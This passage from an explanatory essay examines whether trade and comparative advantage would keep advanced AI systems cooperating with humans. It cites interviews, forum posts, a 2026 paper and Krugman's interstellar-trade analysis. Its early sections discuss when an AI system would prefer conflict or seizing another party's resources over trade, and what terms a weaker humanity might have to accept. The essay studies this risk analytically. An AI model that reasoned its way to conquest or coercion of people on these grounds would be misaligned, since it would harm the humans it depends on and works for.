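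Some critics doubt that human labour would play this part. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the interviewer, Daniel Filan, notes that wages could fall below what people need to live. Explaining a task to a person might also take an AI system more resources than doing it. Salib agrees that both could happen, and that if both sides could foresee a date in the near future when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would probably fight now. A sale in a known ten pieces unravels in the same way, though the result there is an unpaid bill rather than war.

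*AI alignment through comparative advantage*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, adds that an AI system, unlike Alice, can increase the amount of work it can do by getting more hardware. The prime-number example therefore works only if chips stay scarce, however much the AI system wants more of them.

Another LessWrong discussion, *Comparative advantage and AI*, objects that the theory compares trading only with being left alone. In the example of designs and proofs, suppose A seized B's computers and files. A would then have 24 hours a day and both methods, and could make 12 pairs a day, compared with six by trading and four by working alone. Conquest would therefore be better for A than trade if the fighting used few resources.

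Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, turns the question of who needs whom into a formula. Humans and an AI system share a fixed amount of resources. Suppose that the AI system has made resources five times as productive for people, so they need only a fifth of the total to be as well off as before. Suppose also that a smaller share would be enough to keep human labour and institutions going. If the AI system doesn't care about people, a bargain that benefits both sides exists only if

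*θ* < 1 − 1/5 = 0.8,

where *θ* is the fraction of its full productivity that the AI system would keep without people. If it would keep more than 80 per cent, giving up a fifth of the resources costs it more than human help is worth.

The formula does not include the AI system's overall ability. A vastly more capable system would still gain from trade if it needed people enough. If it didn't need them at all, people could do as well as before only if they could impose losses on it worth more than a fifth of its full output. Mohseni assumes, but the model doesn't prove, that greater ability will reduce both the system's need for people and their ability to impose losses on it. The same reasoning applies to a strong AI agent and a weak one.

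Mohseni also shows that peace may leave the weaker side badly off. If people would lose half of what they had before AI in a conflict, they would accept any terms that left them slightly more than half. Mitochondria, which supply most of our cells' energy, are a comparable case. They were once independent bacteria, but most of their genes have moved to the cell's nucleus, which now controls them. The cell has taken over most of the genetic information but still depends on mitochondria for a physical service, and the two are hardly equal partners.

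### Trade across interstellar distances

Even goods that nobody can copy may not be worth trading over very long distances, because the interest forgone during the journey can be large. In *The Theory of Interstellar Trade*, which he calls "a serious analysis of a ridiculous subject", Krugman (2010) considers trade between two planets with round trips that may take several hundred years. At 80 per cent of the speed of light, a journey that takes 100 years by the planets' clocks takes only 60 on the ship. Krugman shows that the merchant should still count 100 years of interest, because a bond left at home would have earned interest for that long.

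Interest therefore adds greatly to the cost of shipping. If a round trip took 300 years and the interest rate were 1 per cent, goods from Earth would have to be about 20 times as expensive on the other planet as on Earth, relative to local goods, to be worth shipping. At 5 per cent, the figure would be more than two million. Information can go by radio, which needs no ship and is faster, so distant agents would trade mostly in information.

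Payment would be difficult. Krugman assumes that investors can own bonds on both planets, and shows that interest rates would then be equal. But if no ships travelled, the owner of a distant bond could be paid only in information, and could not force anyone to send it.

Distance also weakens the threat to stop trading. Suppose A and B are ten light years apart and A receives information worth 10 a year from B. If A breaks their agreement, B finds out ten years later and stops sending, but its earlier messages keep reaching A for another ten years. A loses nothing for 20 years, so at a discount factor of 0.9 the present value of its loss is about 11, instead of 90 if B could respond immediately. At 0.99, the loss is about 810 instead of 990, so only very patient agents would lose much by breaking an agreement at this distance.

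The information they send must also still be useful when it arrives. If A would have made B's discovery within ten years anyway, the message is worthless. A could therefore rely on B's next idea only if B's lead were longer than the time a signal takes. B's reports about its own star's surroundings could remain valuable for much longer, since A can't easily observe the same things, but A would also find it hard to check whether they were true.

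Answers to long calculations would suit this trade better, because some are hard to produce but easy to check. Suppose A has a calculation that would take its computers 100 years, and B has equally fast computers. A could do 60 years of the work and ask B to do the other 40. B's answer would arrive after 20 years of travel and 40 of computing, so A would have the full result in 60 years. A calculation that A could finish within 20 years would not be worth sending. If B also sent A its long calculations, each would rely on the other's chips and energy, although only information would travel between them. Each could keep the answers it received, but would need the other again for the next long calculation.
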